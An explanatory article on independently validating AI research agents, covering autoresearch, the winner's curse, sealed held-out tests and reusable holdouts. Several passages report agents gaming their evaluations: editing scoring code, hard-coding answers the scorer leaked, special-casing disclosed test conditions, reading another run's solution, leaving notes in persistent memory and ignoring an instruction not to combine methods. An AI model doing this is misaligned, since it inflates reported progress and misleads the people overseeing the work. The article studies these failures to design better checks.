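# Independent validation of AI research agents: held-out tests, orthogonal checks, expert review and stopping rules

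## How a research agent can raise its score without improving the result

An AI research agent is a program, built on a large language model, that runs experiments with little or no human help. It proposes a change to the thing under study, such as a piece of code or the settings of another model, tries the change, reads a score and decides what to try next. An agent may repeat this research loop hundreds of times in a few days. The score is a proxy, a measurable number that the loop optimizes in place of the scientific goal, which is usually impractical to measure after every trial. Because the score can improve when the result does not, a rising score is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Independent validation means judging the loop's results by something that played no part in the search.

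### Autoresearch and the "spoiled" validation set

The best-known small example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a loop that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 and that runs on a single graphics processor. It has three files. The agent may edit only the training file, which holds a small language model and the code that trains it. The agent must not change the second file, which prepares the data and computes the score. The human writes the third, a page of plain-language instructions.

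Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. The evaluation code then computes validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. The agent keeps its change if this number falls and otherwise goes back to the previous version. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night.

The agent improved by its own measure. Its score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 experiments, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Karpathy then let it run for two days, and it found about 20 improvements in about 700 experiments. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), he concluded that a swarm of agents could work in the same way on any metric that is efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient proxy.

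All of those experiments used the same validation data. According to VentureBeat, a researcher with the user name alexisthual asked on the project's discussion page whether "launching that many experiments will eventually 'spoil' the validation set". With enough runs, the surviving settings might suit only that sample of text.

Neither VentureBeat nor the blogger adlrocha reports a direct reply from Karpathy to alexisthual. VentureBeat quotes Karpathy as saying "these are real and substantial gains", but he was answering a different user, samionb, who doubted that such a small drop in the score was noticeable. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha writes that Karpathy acknowledged the overfitting risk in the thread, but doesn't quote him.

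The later test of the changes is better evidence than anything either of them wrote. Karpathy applied the 20 or so improvements together to a larger model, and the time it needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is transfer, which means that a gain holds on data or conditions the loop did not use. Luck on the small model's validation text could hardly cut the larger model's time by 11 percent, so a good part of the gain was probably real. But the test measured all the changes together, so some of them may have contributed nothing.

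Karpathy posted a chart of an early run, and readers noticed that the last improvement was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A seed is an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and there is no reason for one to be better than another, so the gain was probably due to chance. In a later session, seed 137 brought no gain. Other changes also failed to reproduce, and adlrocha quotes Karpathy as calling them "fragile."

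The question came up again within two weeks on the forum Hacker News, in the discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, which hopechong (2026) submitted. A user called rfw300 could not tell whether the improvements were broadly useful ideas or "industrialized overfitting" to one combination of model, dataset and hardware. Another user asked why autoresearch should face a higher bar than human research. That is a fair question, since human researchers also tune against one validation set for years. But they seldom run a hundred trials in a night, and the number of trials partly determines how far off a winning score is.

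### Four causes of a false gain

"Overfitting" in these discussions covers several different failures. A score can rise without any improvement in the result for at least four reasons:

- Chance in picking the best of many trials. An agent tries a hundred equally good variants, and the one with the luckiest test looks best.
- Overfitting through adaptive reuse, which means testing on the same data again after earlier results on it have shaped the next candidate. An agent reads the ten questions that its classifier got wrong and writes a special rule for each.
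- Proxy gaming, or raising the proxy by a route that does not serve the goal, whether or not anything intends it. An agent with the task of making a program pass its tests edits the tests.
- A test that does not represent the real task. A change speeds up the first five minutes of training and leaves the model worse after five days.

Chance and adaptive reuse can both inflate the best candidate's score. Chance does so even when someone writes down a hundred candidates before seeing any result. With adaptive reuse, earlier results guide later proposals, so the candidates themselves come to reflect peculiarities of the test data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) formalizes this process. An agent trains a model, queries a fixed validation set, uses the response to decide what to try next, and after $T$ such queries reports its best model and that model's validation error.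 The gap between the reported error and the error on the whole population of cases can in principle be large, because the agent may have tuned, knowingly or not, to the particular samples.

Some loops reuse evaluation data more than usual. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a system that builds specialist models by autoresearch. The system uses one evaluation set to find a model's errors, choose among the repaired versions and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the risk of adaptive overfitting and recommends keeping a separate test set for the final report.

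Proxy gaming can raise a score even when the sample is large and chance plays no part. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, collected cases in late 2025. Evaluators at METR, which tests AI models, had seen models modify the scoring code or obtain the answer the grader checked against. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software projects, agents had searched the project's version history for information about its future state. Some GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, detect when they are being benchmarked and behave differently. Agents in autoresearch-style loops can use simpler tricks. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing the seed and narrowing the validation split to an easier or smaller part of the data.

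NIST argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution respects the evaluator's intent. If it doesn't, the test no longer measures what its designers think it measures, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. The same standard should apply to a research loop, because a loop that keeps whatever scores better will keep a change that exploits a loophole as readily as one based on a real insight.

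These categories overlap. Seed 137 is a lucky draw, but choosing a seed for its score is also proxy gaming, because it raises the score in a way that cannot serve the goal. The labels are useful mainly because the causes need different remedies. A fresh sample of test cases exposes luck and overfitting, but it doesn't expose a loophole if the same faulty grader scores the new sample, or show that the test measures the wrong thing.

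On Hacker News, a user called herf asked how Autoresearch's five-minute runs could show that a change would not harm the performance a model eventually reaches. A numerical shortcut might speed up training at first but then introduce so much noise that training stalls. Fresh validation text would not reveal this, because the model really is better at five minutes. Another user, gwern, suggested fitting curves to the progress of each run, extrapolating them, and periodically reviving rejected candidates for longer runs. The problem is worse when the proxy is further from the goal. VentureBeat describes a marketing version of the loop in which an agent rewrites emails and keeps the version that draws more positive replies, but a positive reply may not lead to a sale.

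An accidental bug in the evaluator differs from all of these because it can distort scores before any search begins. Suppose the scoring script silently skips every case that takes too long to run. Even the first candidate's score is then wrong. The error did not arise through selection, and it can be fixed by correcting the script and scoring everything again. Such a bug can lower scores as easily as raise them. In a loop, however, it soon becomes a route for proxy gaming, as the agent starts keeping changes because they make hard cases time out.

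### How lucky is the best of a hundred?

The share due to chance is the one that simple arithmetic can estimate. Take a test of 1,000 cases and a candidate whose true accuracy is 80 percent. Its measured accuracy will vary from one sample of cases to another, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126,$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose that an agent produces 100 candidates, all with a true accuracy of exactly 80 percent, and that the noise in each score is independent of the others, as it would be if each candidate had its own 1,000 cases. The scores scatter around 80 in a roughly normal distribution. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 83.2 percent, 3.2 points better than it is, and on a fresh set of cases it falls back to 80 on average.

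The error grows slowly with the number of trials. The best of 10 trials looks 1.9 points better than it is, and the best of 1,000 looks about 4.1 points better. Adding test cases helps more reliably, since four times as many cases halve the error. A stopping rule is a condition, preferably fixed in advance, that ends a search or a line of research. It also limits the error, by capping the number of trials.

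Candidates are rarely all equal, of course, and if some are truly better then picking the top score does find better ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers both situations. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, $e$ the standard error of the noise specific to each candidate, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (2.5 for $K = 100$). The best-scoring candidate then looks too good by, on average,

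$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

With $s = 0$, this gives the 3.2 points of the example. If the true differences are as large as the noise, so that $s = e \approx 1.3$ points, the winner leads the average candidate by about 4.5 points, and half of that lead is real. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. It is strongest when the candidates barely differ, which is roughly the case when a loop works on an already well-tuned program.

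Assuming independent noise usually overstates the winner's expected excess, because in practice a loop scores all its candidates on the same cases. If the sample has too many easy questions, every candidate's score rises and the ranking stays the same. The ranking of two candidates depends only on the cases where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose any two of the 100 candidates differ in this way on 10 percent of the cases, rather than the 32 percent that independent noise would imply. The noise specific to each candidate then shrinks to about 0.7 points and the winner's expected excess to 1.8. Hu and Tang, whose candidates were rewrites of one instruction, found that between 44 and 60 percent of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to the candidate. The rest came from the test items and the current version, which all the rewrites in a round shared.

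Scoring candidates on the same cases does not cancel every kind of noise. In autoresearch, part of the scatter comes from the training run itself, as seed 137 showed, so two runs scored on the same validation text can still differ by chance. Similarly, Hu and Tang point out that when agents' behaviour varies between attempts, any of that extra noise specific to an individual candidate makes the winner's curse larger.

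Selection noise also lets harmful changes through. If a change truly lowers accuracy by one point and the standard error of a measured gain is also one point, the change will look like an improvement about one time in six, and the log will then record a gain of about half a point. Accepting a change that scored better on the test but is no real improvement is a false promotion. Hu and Tang had reason to worry about false promotions because, in their experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39 percent of later rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they were meant to replace.

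The formula describes a single choice on fresh data. Hu and Tang measured what happens when a loop reuses the same items every round. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used. In runs whose design they had fixed beforehand, the final score on a reused set of 16 items was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on those 600. With 256 reused items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

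The 20 points should not be carried over to autoresearch, because 16 items is a tiny test and Hu and Tang did not study agents that write code. Their finding that a loop can keep reporting gains after real improvement has stopped is more likely to apply. A somewhat newer model that began with a one-sentence instruction made large real gains on both sorting tasks. When the researchers started it from an already competent instruction, loops with 16 items reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two tasks, while accuracy on the unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

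### What a gate can catch

The remedy starts with separating the search set from the held-out set. The search set is the data whose scores guide the loop. Many papers call it the validation set, which is misleading because it validates very little after an agent has optimized against it overnight. A held-out set consists of data or conditions that play no part in the search and serve only to judge its result. The 600 items in Hu and Tang's experiments were a held-out set. A user on the Hacker News thread recalled a case in which a second chip was, in effect, the held-out test. An automated search had designed a circuit on one programmable chip that exploited that chip's electrical defects, and the design failed on another chip of the same model from the same lot.

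A validator is anything that judges a result. It can be a held-out set, a program, a proof checker, a laboratory instrument, a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades or reviews the agent's work. A gate is a point at which a result must pass a validator before anyone accepts it or develops it further. The keep-or-discard step in autoresearch is therefore a gate, with the search set as its validator. It is a weak gate because the loop is designed to find changes that pass it.

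A numerical example shows how quickly a gate loses its value. Say a gate wrongly passes 5 percent of worthless changes. If an agent submits one finished result and it passes, that is decent evidence. If the agent may submit a hundred worthless changes, each with its own independent 5 percent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is over 99 percent. A pass then reveals little more than the agent's persistence. Detailed feedback makes things worse, because the agent no longer has to wait for luck and can aim at whatever the gate gets wrong. A gate that can err is therefore able to catch a false gain only so long as the loop has not been optimizing against that gate. (The exception is a validator with practically no false passes, such as a sound proof checker on a correctly stated theorem, where the thousandth attempt is as trustworthy as the first.)

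A dataset stops being held out and becomes a search set as soon as its results influence what the agent tries or which run it reports, even if the file is named "test". An audit of two AI scientist systems found this mistake. The same thing happens when a researcher dislikes the held-out score, rewrites the agent's instructions and starts again.

Even a small test set kept out of the loop helps. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 unused items, which took a tenth of the resources used by the search. This removed the average bias from the loop's reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains in question, and they estimate that confirming an improvement of a few points would take a few hundred items.

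Researchers hold four broad views on what should stay outside the agent's research loop. Some keep part of the data sealed until the search is over, so that nothing the agent did can have depended on it. Others would let the agent consult the same test repeatedly but limit how much each answer reveals, so that it learns little about the particular cases. A third group relies on an orthogonal check, one whose likely errors have different causes from those of the method that produced the result, because more data of the same kind will not expose a faulty grader. A fourth relies on experts who read the work and outside groups who repeat it, because a person can notice that the question was wrong even when every score looks good.

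## The case for a sealed test opened after the search

A research loop can adapt only to information that reaches it, so supporters of a sealed test propose letting the agent search freely on the search set, freezing the version it selects, and scoring that version once on data that no part of the search has touched. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) call this certifying after the search, as opposed to constraining the loop during it.

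A sealed test can be used to evaluate an agent's result without knowing how the agent searched. The agent may have run ten trials or ten thousand, studied every error, or tuned its result to peculiarities of the search set. None of this biases the sealed score, because the researcher fixed the candidate before anyone looked at the test. The ordinary statistics for measuring one candidate once are therefore enough.

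Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves a bound that shows how much this saves. Suppose a test has $N$ cases drawn independently, scores on each case span a range of width $B$, and the loop has received $k$ bits of feedback about those cases. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the measured score then exceeds the true one by no more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

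For one frozen candidate and an unopened test, the first term in the numerator disappears. A sealed test then needs about 150 cases to give 95 percent confidence that the score is too high by at most a tenth of its range. If a loop has already run ten rounds on the test cases and learned only whether each candidate beat the last, the test needs about 530. With the detailed feedback in Gallego's own experiments, the number rises to about 67,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so a particular loop may overfit far less, but a sealed test removes the need to estimate how much it overfits.

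### The protocol

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the data before the search begins into a training part, a search set and a held-out set. Closely related cases should stay on the same side. Chemists often split by scaffold, the core structure of a molecule, so that the test does not consist of near-copies of the training molecules.
2. Hide the right answers for the held-out set from the agent.
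3. Let the agent search, with the scoring program outside its reach and a log of every attempt.
4. Freeze one version, using only the search scores to choose it.
5. Retrain that version from scratch. Its search score should come out as before, which checks that the record is accurate.
6. Score it once on the held-out set.
7. Report both scores, because the gap between them estimates how much the search score exaggerated.

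Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted autoresearch along these lines, adding a complete log as a fourth file to the original three. Shin took the second step further than most by not assembling the held-out data until the search had ended, so the agent could not find it in the working directory.

### What the gains look like after the test

Ning and colleagues applied the full procedure to 36 tasks, such as predicting how long a drug stays in the body or whether a particular liver enzyme breaks it down. Of these tasks, 22 come from TDC, ten from MoleculeNet and four from Polaris, all public collections. The agents started from a strong conventional model, which left few easy improvements. The agents could change the features that describe each molecule, change the model and its training code, or add training data from other sources.

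To keep the kinds of change separate, the evaluation program restored files from clean copies before every trial, except those of the kind under study, so any gain could come only from that kind of change. Each kind got about 100 trials on TDC and had a target of 30 on the other two collections.

An agent that adds training data can accidentally include test molecules, because public chemistry databases copy from one another. Ning and colleagues therefore filter new data before it enters the training set. The filter removes molecules already in the benchmark, even in a different salt form, and any molecule very similar to one in the test. It also rejects a whole file if more than 5 percent of the test molecules appear in it. The agents repeatedly proposed files that failed this rule. Two human drug databases contained 88 and 89 percent of the relevant test molecules, and a set of mutagenicity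 results contained 64 percent. Eighteen other sources passed the filter and added 1,666 rows.

The table shows the average improvement over the starting model, first on the search set and then on the held-out test. A value of 0.041 means 4.1 percent. For each task, the last row uses the kind of change that did best on the search set.

| Kind of change | TDC | MoleculeNet | Polaris |
|---|---|---|---|
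| Features | 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.020 → 0.010 | 0.028 → −0.014 |
| Model | 0.041 → 0.003 | 0.018 → 0.023 | 0.066 → 0.042 |
| Data | 0.032 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.022 → −0.019 |
| Best kind per task | 0.054 → 0.013 | 0.027 → 0.011 | 0.066 → 0.042 |

On TDC, changing the model had the best search scores, but adding data gained about four times as much on the test. On Polaris, the gains from changing the model mostly held up on the test, and an ordinary automatic tuning program with the same number of trials gained no more than 0.010.

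The averages combine gains and losses. The agents' search scores justified a change on 33 of the 36 tasks. On the test, 21 of those changes helped and 12 hurt, four of them by less than one percent. For Caco-2, a laboratory measure of how well drugs cross the gut wall, a 13 percent improvement on the search set became a 9 percent loss on the test. For one of the liver-enzyme tasks, a small table of drug interactions from the US Food and Drug Administration improved results by 22 percent on the search set and 17 percent on the test.

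Ning and colleagues attribute the TDC model failure to selection variance (the winner's curse), because the agents picked the best of a hundred trials on a small search set. They attribute the Polaris data failure to distribution shift. The added measurements came from laboratory assays unlike those behind the Polaris test, so they pulled the model towards the wrong target even though the contamination filter had removed every test molecule.

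The evidence for the first explanation is weaker than it looks. After the search, Ning and colleagues re-scored seven successive versions from the TDC model search. The search score rose from 0.021 to 0.035 over these versions, but the gap between search and test scores stayed at about 0.034. If luck over a growing number of trials fully explained the gap, it should have widened. Ning and colleagues attribute the early gap to a noisy search set, but a lasting difference between the molecules in the search and test sets would produce the same pattern. The held-out score also rose, from −0.014 to 0.002, so the agents made some real progress from a bad start.

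Shin's agents looked for ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. The simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Three independent searches, with 661 experiments in all, used data up to 2016 and found methods with errors 14, 49 and 19 percent lower than the average's. On data from 2017 to 2025, the first two methods still had lower errors than the average, by 5.5 and 19 percent, but the third method's error was 9 percent higher.

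More searching did not always mean more overfitting. Shin also tested simpler versions produced along the way. In the first search, an early version did 2.7 percent worse than the average on the later years, an intermediate one did 0.4 percent worse, and only the final version beat the average. So the search improved the method, even though it also inflated its own score.

A good sealed score is evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but not that the agent did the task it was given. The written instructions asked for a way to tune one particular forecasting method and included the sentence "Do not try to combine with other methods." They also encouraged more radical approaches if the agent ran out of ideas. The log showed that the most successful search largely abandoned the assigned method. The search that stayed closest to it failed the test.

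### Testing under different conditions

Ordinary fresh test cases would have missed most of the failures in Gallego's study of GPU kernels. In each round, a language model received the task description, the current best kernel and the measured speeds from the previous attempt, and wrote a new version. The harness compiled it, checked its output, timed it in three configurations (settings such as grid size or the kind of arithmetic) and kept it only if the combined score improved. After 10 to 15 rounds, the harness ran the final kernel once in a configuration that had never been used in the feedback.

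The study covered 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Nobody asked them to game the benchmark. In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5 percent faster than the starting one in the measured configurations. In 16 of these, or 30 percent, it was less than 5 percent faster in the held-out configuration or gave the wrong output there. Gallego read the code of the winners and found four ways in which a kernel could depend on the benchmark:

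- Tuning only the measured case (nine failures). In one cryptographic task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus wrote a separate fast path for degree 2, which made the kernel 8.1 times faster. At degree 3 it ran at 0.9 times its original speed.
- Errors in the unmeasured case (two failures). A kernel by Gemini was 36.5 times faster in the number system that the search measured. Its code for a second number system contained a wrong constant, which did no harm until the held-out test ran that code. GPT-5.5 got the constant right in the same task and kept a 27-fold gain.
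- Special code for a disclosed test. By mistake, one task description named the hash function in the held-out configuration, and Gemini wrote a branch for exactly that function. Four kernels of this kind passed the test, so the 30 percent leaves them out.
- A strategy that suits only the measured data (three failures). Gemini wrote a kernel that sorts points into buckets and works well if the points are spread evenly. When one bucket received over a third of them, a 6.9-fold gain shrank to 2 percent.

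The other two failures were benign. In one, Opus made a wave simulation 26 percent faster in the measured configurations, but in the held-out configuration both the old and new kernels already ran at 97 percent of the hardware's limit, leaving little room for improvement. A failure rate alone would not distinguish this case from the failure involving the wrong constant.

The 30 percent figure is rough. It comes from one type of chip and one search per model and task. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one success recurred, another did not, and the degree-2 kernel failed again, but because of different code. Language models did the grading, and a second model that could not see the first one's grades agreed with it in 15 of 21 cases. The sorting into categories is therefore debatable, but anyone can check the mechanisms in the published code.

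### Keeping the test sealed

Three of the task descriptions in Gallego's study accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration. To test the effect of this in a controlled experiment, Gallego reran all three models on those tasks, once with the disclosure and once without it. With the disclosure, four of the nine kernels contained special code for the test. The same models wrote no such code for those four kernels when the disclosure was removed. In one case, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.3 times the original speed in the held-out configuration with the disclosure, and at 0.68 times without it.

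But more kernels passed without the disclosure, eight of nine rather than seven. Two kernels for the same task had failed with the disclosure, and their replacements passed without it. Each combination had only one search, so this may well be chance. The experiment is good evidence that a leaked test condition leads to code written for that condition. It is much less certain how much such leaks inflate pass rates, because that comparison rests on a single pair of searches.

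An agent may be able to guess a held-out test even if it is kept secret. In one task, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the held-out digest width without being told it, because 32 bytes is a standard size in cryptography. This did no harm, because it had tuned the other sizes equally well. Gallego advises against using held-out conditions that come from a short public list. In two of the scientific tasks, the models had written special code for grid sizes that were powers of two, and the tests exposed these overfitted kernels only because the held-out sizes, 192 and 1536, were not powers of two.

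Gallego also proves a version of this advice. Suppose a program has special code for $L$ named values, each of which shifts the score by at most $\sigma$, and no single value has a probability above $\mu$ of being in the test. With $N$ independent test conditions, the expected inflation of the score is at most

$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}.$$

A kernel with branches for three standard settings can cover a menu of three. If the size is instead drawn from 100,000 values, $\mu$ is tiny and a few branches hardly help. This result applies only to programs that single out particular values. The bucket-sorting kernel relied on a general assumption about the data, so a larger menu would not have exposed it.

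Gallego also recommends that the test measure speed as well as correctness, since eight of the nine kernels in the first group gave correct output but ran slower than the original. A text search for branches on configuration values is a quick first check, but it misses cases. One kernel with no such branch fell to 0.34 times its original speed because the held-out configuration used a shared routine 15 times per thread instead of three and ran out of fast memory. Written prohibitions did not help either. The description of the polynomial task forbade building the degree into the program in advance, so the kernel read the degree while running and then branched on it. Gallego also recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the rate.

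Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found other leaks in a task from an app for people who memorize the Quran. The agents had to write a program that takes an error-prone speech transcript, identifies the verses recited, divides the transcript by verse and rejects recordings that are not recitation. The score adds up the three kinds of error, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

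In the first study, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex each made three runs using all 258 recordings as the search set. Codex reached an average of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. However, each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while the Claude Code programs contained none. One Codex program recognized a particular garbled transcript and returned its verse. The scoring program had printed the right answer after each miss, and Codex had used those answers.

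For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings, stopped printing the answers, told both agents about the held-out set and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coded verse numbers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, nobody can tell how much the held-out set contributed.

They had also registered three predictions: Codex would lose far more than Claude Code between search and test, its lead would narrow or reverse, and every program would still beat one that rejects everything. The first and third held. The lead also vanished, but not because Codex's programs transferred badly, which was the expected reason. On finding and dividing verses, Codex had an average held-out error of 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code. Codex's long effort to lower its search score was partly wasted, but it did not damage the underlying method.

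Several early runs went wrong before the researchers tightened the isolation. One Codex run used a shared version history to read old logs and another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs" in its own persistent memory. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and drew up five rules:

- Score the final program on data the loop never touches, and report the gap.
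- Never include right answers in failure reports.
- Start each run from a fresh copy with no shared history, old logs or test data, instead of telling the agent not to look.
- Check the agent's own memory and settings, which can carry information from one run to the next.
- Report the parts of a score separately, and register predictions in advance.

The hardest leak to prevent is through the model's training. Shin's agents ran on a model released in 2026, and the held-out years were 2017 to 2025. The model may have already known what happened to the euro area's economy in those years, including the pandemic slump, even though the directory held no such data. Shin therefore treats the held-out result as a guardrail, not proof. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from downloading the answers, but only testing on data from after the model was trained can rule out the model remembering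 them.

### Objections and replies

The drawback is that a sealed test works only once. It can't steer the search, so an agent may run a hundred trials without progress before anyone finds out. A researcher who sends the agent back to work after a bad result is using the test as a search set.

A held-out test can't independently check a program it was used to choose, even if the choice was only among finished programs. Askarbekuly and colleagues put the program with the best held-out score into their app, and they acknowledge that the test influenced this choice. They report an error of 0.079, about a tenth of the old hand-built system's 0.760. Picking the best of several programs makes 0.079 a little optimistic. A bigger problem with this comparison is that 0.5 of the old system's 0.760 came from one recording that it should have rejected. On finding and dividing verses, the new program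 was about three times better, which is probably too large an improvement for lucky selection to explain.

Defenders can answer that researchers may score many versions on a sealed test, as long as the scores don't influence their decisions. On TDC, Ning and colleagues scored three selected versions and seven earlier ones on the same test molecules. This did no harm, because the search scores had already settled which versions to select. A researcher who expects several stages can also seal several test sets at the start, or wait for new data to arrive. Both are difficult when data are scarce. Shin, for example, had only 36 observations from nine years of economic growth data. Others therefore prefer to reuse one test and limit what each result reveals.

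Small sealed tests are also noisy. The held-out recordings in the Quran study included only two that were not recitation, and a mistake on either adds 0.5 to a run's total error. Codex made one such mistake in three runs, which raised its average total error to 0.251, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, although Codex did better on everything else. Even the best of Shin's three methods had a p-value of 0.127, so it would not be very surprising for a method no better than the average to show as large a lead by chance.

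Noise in a sealed score is as likely to lower it as to raise it, whereas the winning search score tends to be too high. An unbiased score with a wide margin of error is better than a precise-looking one with an unknown bias, but the sealed score may still be too imprecise to tell a small improvement from none.

A test drawn from the same source as the search set also inherits that source's mistakes. In the Quran study, both agents independently pointed out that one training recording seemed to have the wrong label, and human reviewers agreed. If that recording had been in the test set, a program that got it right would have lost points. Adding more transcripts wouldn't show whether the app misjudges pronunciation either, because transcripts don't record how the words were pronounced.

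Defenders accept this limit but say a sealed test can differ more from the search set. Shin used later years, Ning and colleagues used molecules with different scaffolds for some of their tests, and Gallego changed the configuration. The more the test differs, though, the harder a failure is to interpret, because the method may be sound and the new conditions unusual. Researchers can sometimes check whether unusual conditions explain the failure. Shin recalculated the results without the four pandemic quarters of 2020, and the third method still did worse than the simple average, by 17 percent compared with 9 percent when those quarters were included.

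## The case for reusing a test while limiting what it reveals

A sealed test settles one decision, but a long search requires a decision after every round about whether to keep or drop a change. A bad change kept in round 3 becomes the starting point for round 4. Few researchers have enough data to run a fresh test for every decision, so supporters of reuse limit how much information the test returns each time it is used.

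Supporters argue that a loop can overfit only to what it has learned about the test. If a hundred trials have returned only a few bits of information about the test, the hundredth candidate can't depend on it very much. The test is no longer strictly held out, but its scores can still be trustworthy, and supporters can calculate how far off a score may be.

### Counting the possible histories

Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk of a misleading score on a test of $n$ independently drawn cases, each scored between 0 and 1. If someone fixes a candidate before opening the test, the probability that its measured and true scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

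An agent's final candidate isn't fixed before the test is opened, because it depends on the test's earlier answers. But if everything else stays constant, including the agent's training data, instructions and random choices, each possible sequence of answers leads to one candidate. If there are $M$ possible sequences, the search can end in at most $M$ candidates, and someone could in principle list them all before opening the test. The test data only determine which candidate on the list the search reaches.

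The chance that at least one of the $M$ candidates has a misleading score is at most $M$ times the chance for one, or $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the basic bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the measured and true scores is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this way of counting to analyse repeated tests on the same data, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* applies it to research agents. Gallego's bound is the special case in which every answer is yes or no, so $k$ answers allow $M = 2^k$ histories.

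The formula uses only the logarithm of the number of histories, $M$, so even a very large $M$ can be tolerable. The table applies the formula to 100 trials on a test of 10,000 pass/fail cases, with $\delta = 0.05$.

| What the loop learns from 100 trials | Possible histories | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.4 points |
| Yes or no, with at most five yeses | about 79 million | 3.3 points |
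| Yes or no, in any combination | $2^{100}$ | 6.0 points |
| The exact number of cases passed | $10{,}001^{100}$ | 21.5 points |

Splitting the same 10,000 cases into 100 sealed tests would leave 100 cases for each trial, and the formula would give an error bound of 13.6 points for any one test. By this measure, reusing the whole test and revealing only yes-or-no answers is better than using a small, fresh test for each trial.

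The second row has a much smaller error than the third because an answer that is nearly always "no" carries little information. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* uses this in a scheme where the agent learns only whether each model beats the best so far. The first model always counts as an improvement, so there are at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ ways to reach the $j$-th improvement in $T$ trials. With 50 trials and 5,000 cases, the possible error grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The agents in that study performed nearly as well with this limited feedback.

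### The reusable holdout

Sometimes an analyst needs a number rather than a yes or no. Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout to provide one. The analyst has full access to the training data but can reach the holdout only through the program. For each proposed model, the program compares the model's average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. The analyst then learns only that the model has not overfitted badly. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, the program stops returning scores.

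The program also adds noise to the threshold so that repeated borderline questions can't precisely determine the holdout score. The aim is differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing any single case would barely change the probabilities of the answers. An analyst who can't detect a single case's effect can't tailor a model to it. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats the limit on overfitted questions as a weakness and proposes a mechanism that returns only binary answers.

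Dwork and colleagues used pure noise to show the danger of an unprotected holdout. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small in either. The analyst then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest correlations in the training data.

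No classifier can be right more than 50 percent of the time on such data, but the ordinary holdout showed an accuracy of over 63 percent. The analyst had consulted the holdout only once before the final score, but had read off thousands of correlations then. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most 4 percentage points. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, so the program hadn't simply blocked everything.

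These simulations used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. For example, with 100 questions, a budget of ten and answers within 10 points of the truth, their theorem needs about 14 million holdout cases at 95 percent confidence. The simulations are evidence that the idea works on one kind of problem, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

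### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions many times and see their position on a public leaderboard. Its mechanism stores each entrant's best score. If a new submission beats that score by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old score again, and the entrant doesn't learn how close the submission came.

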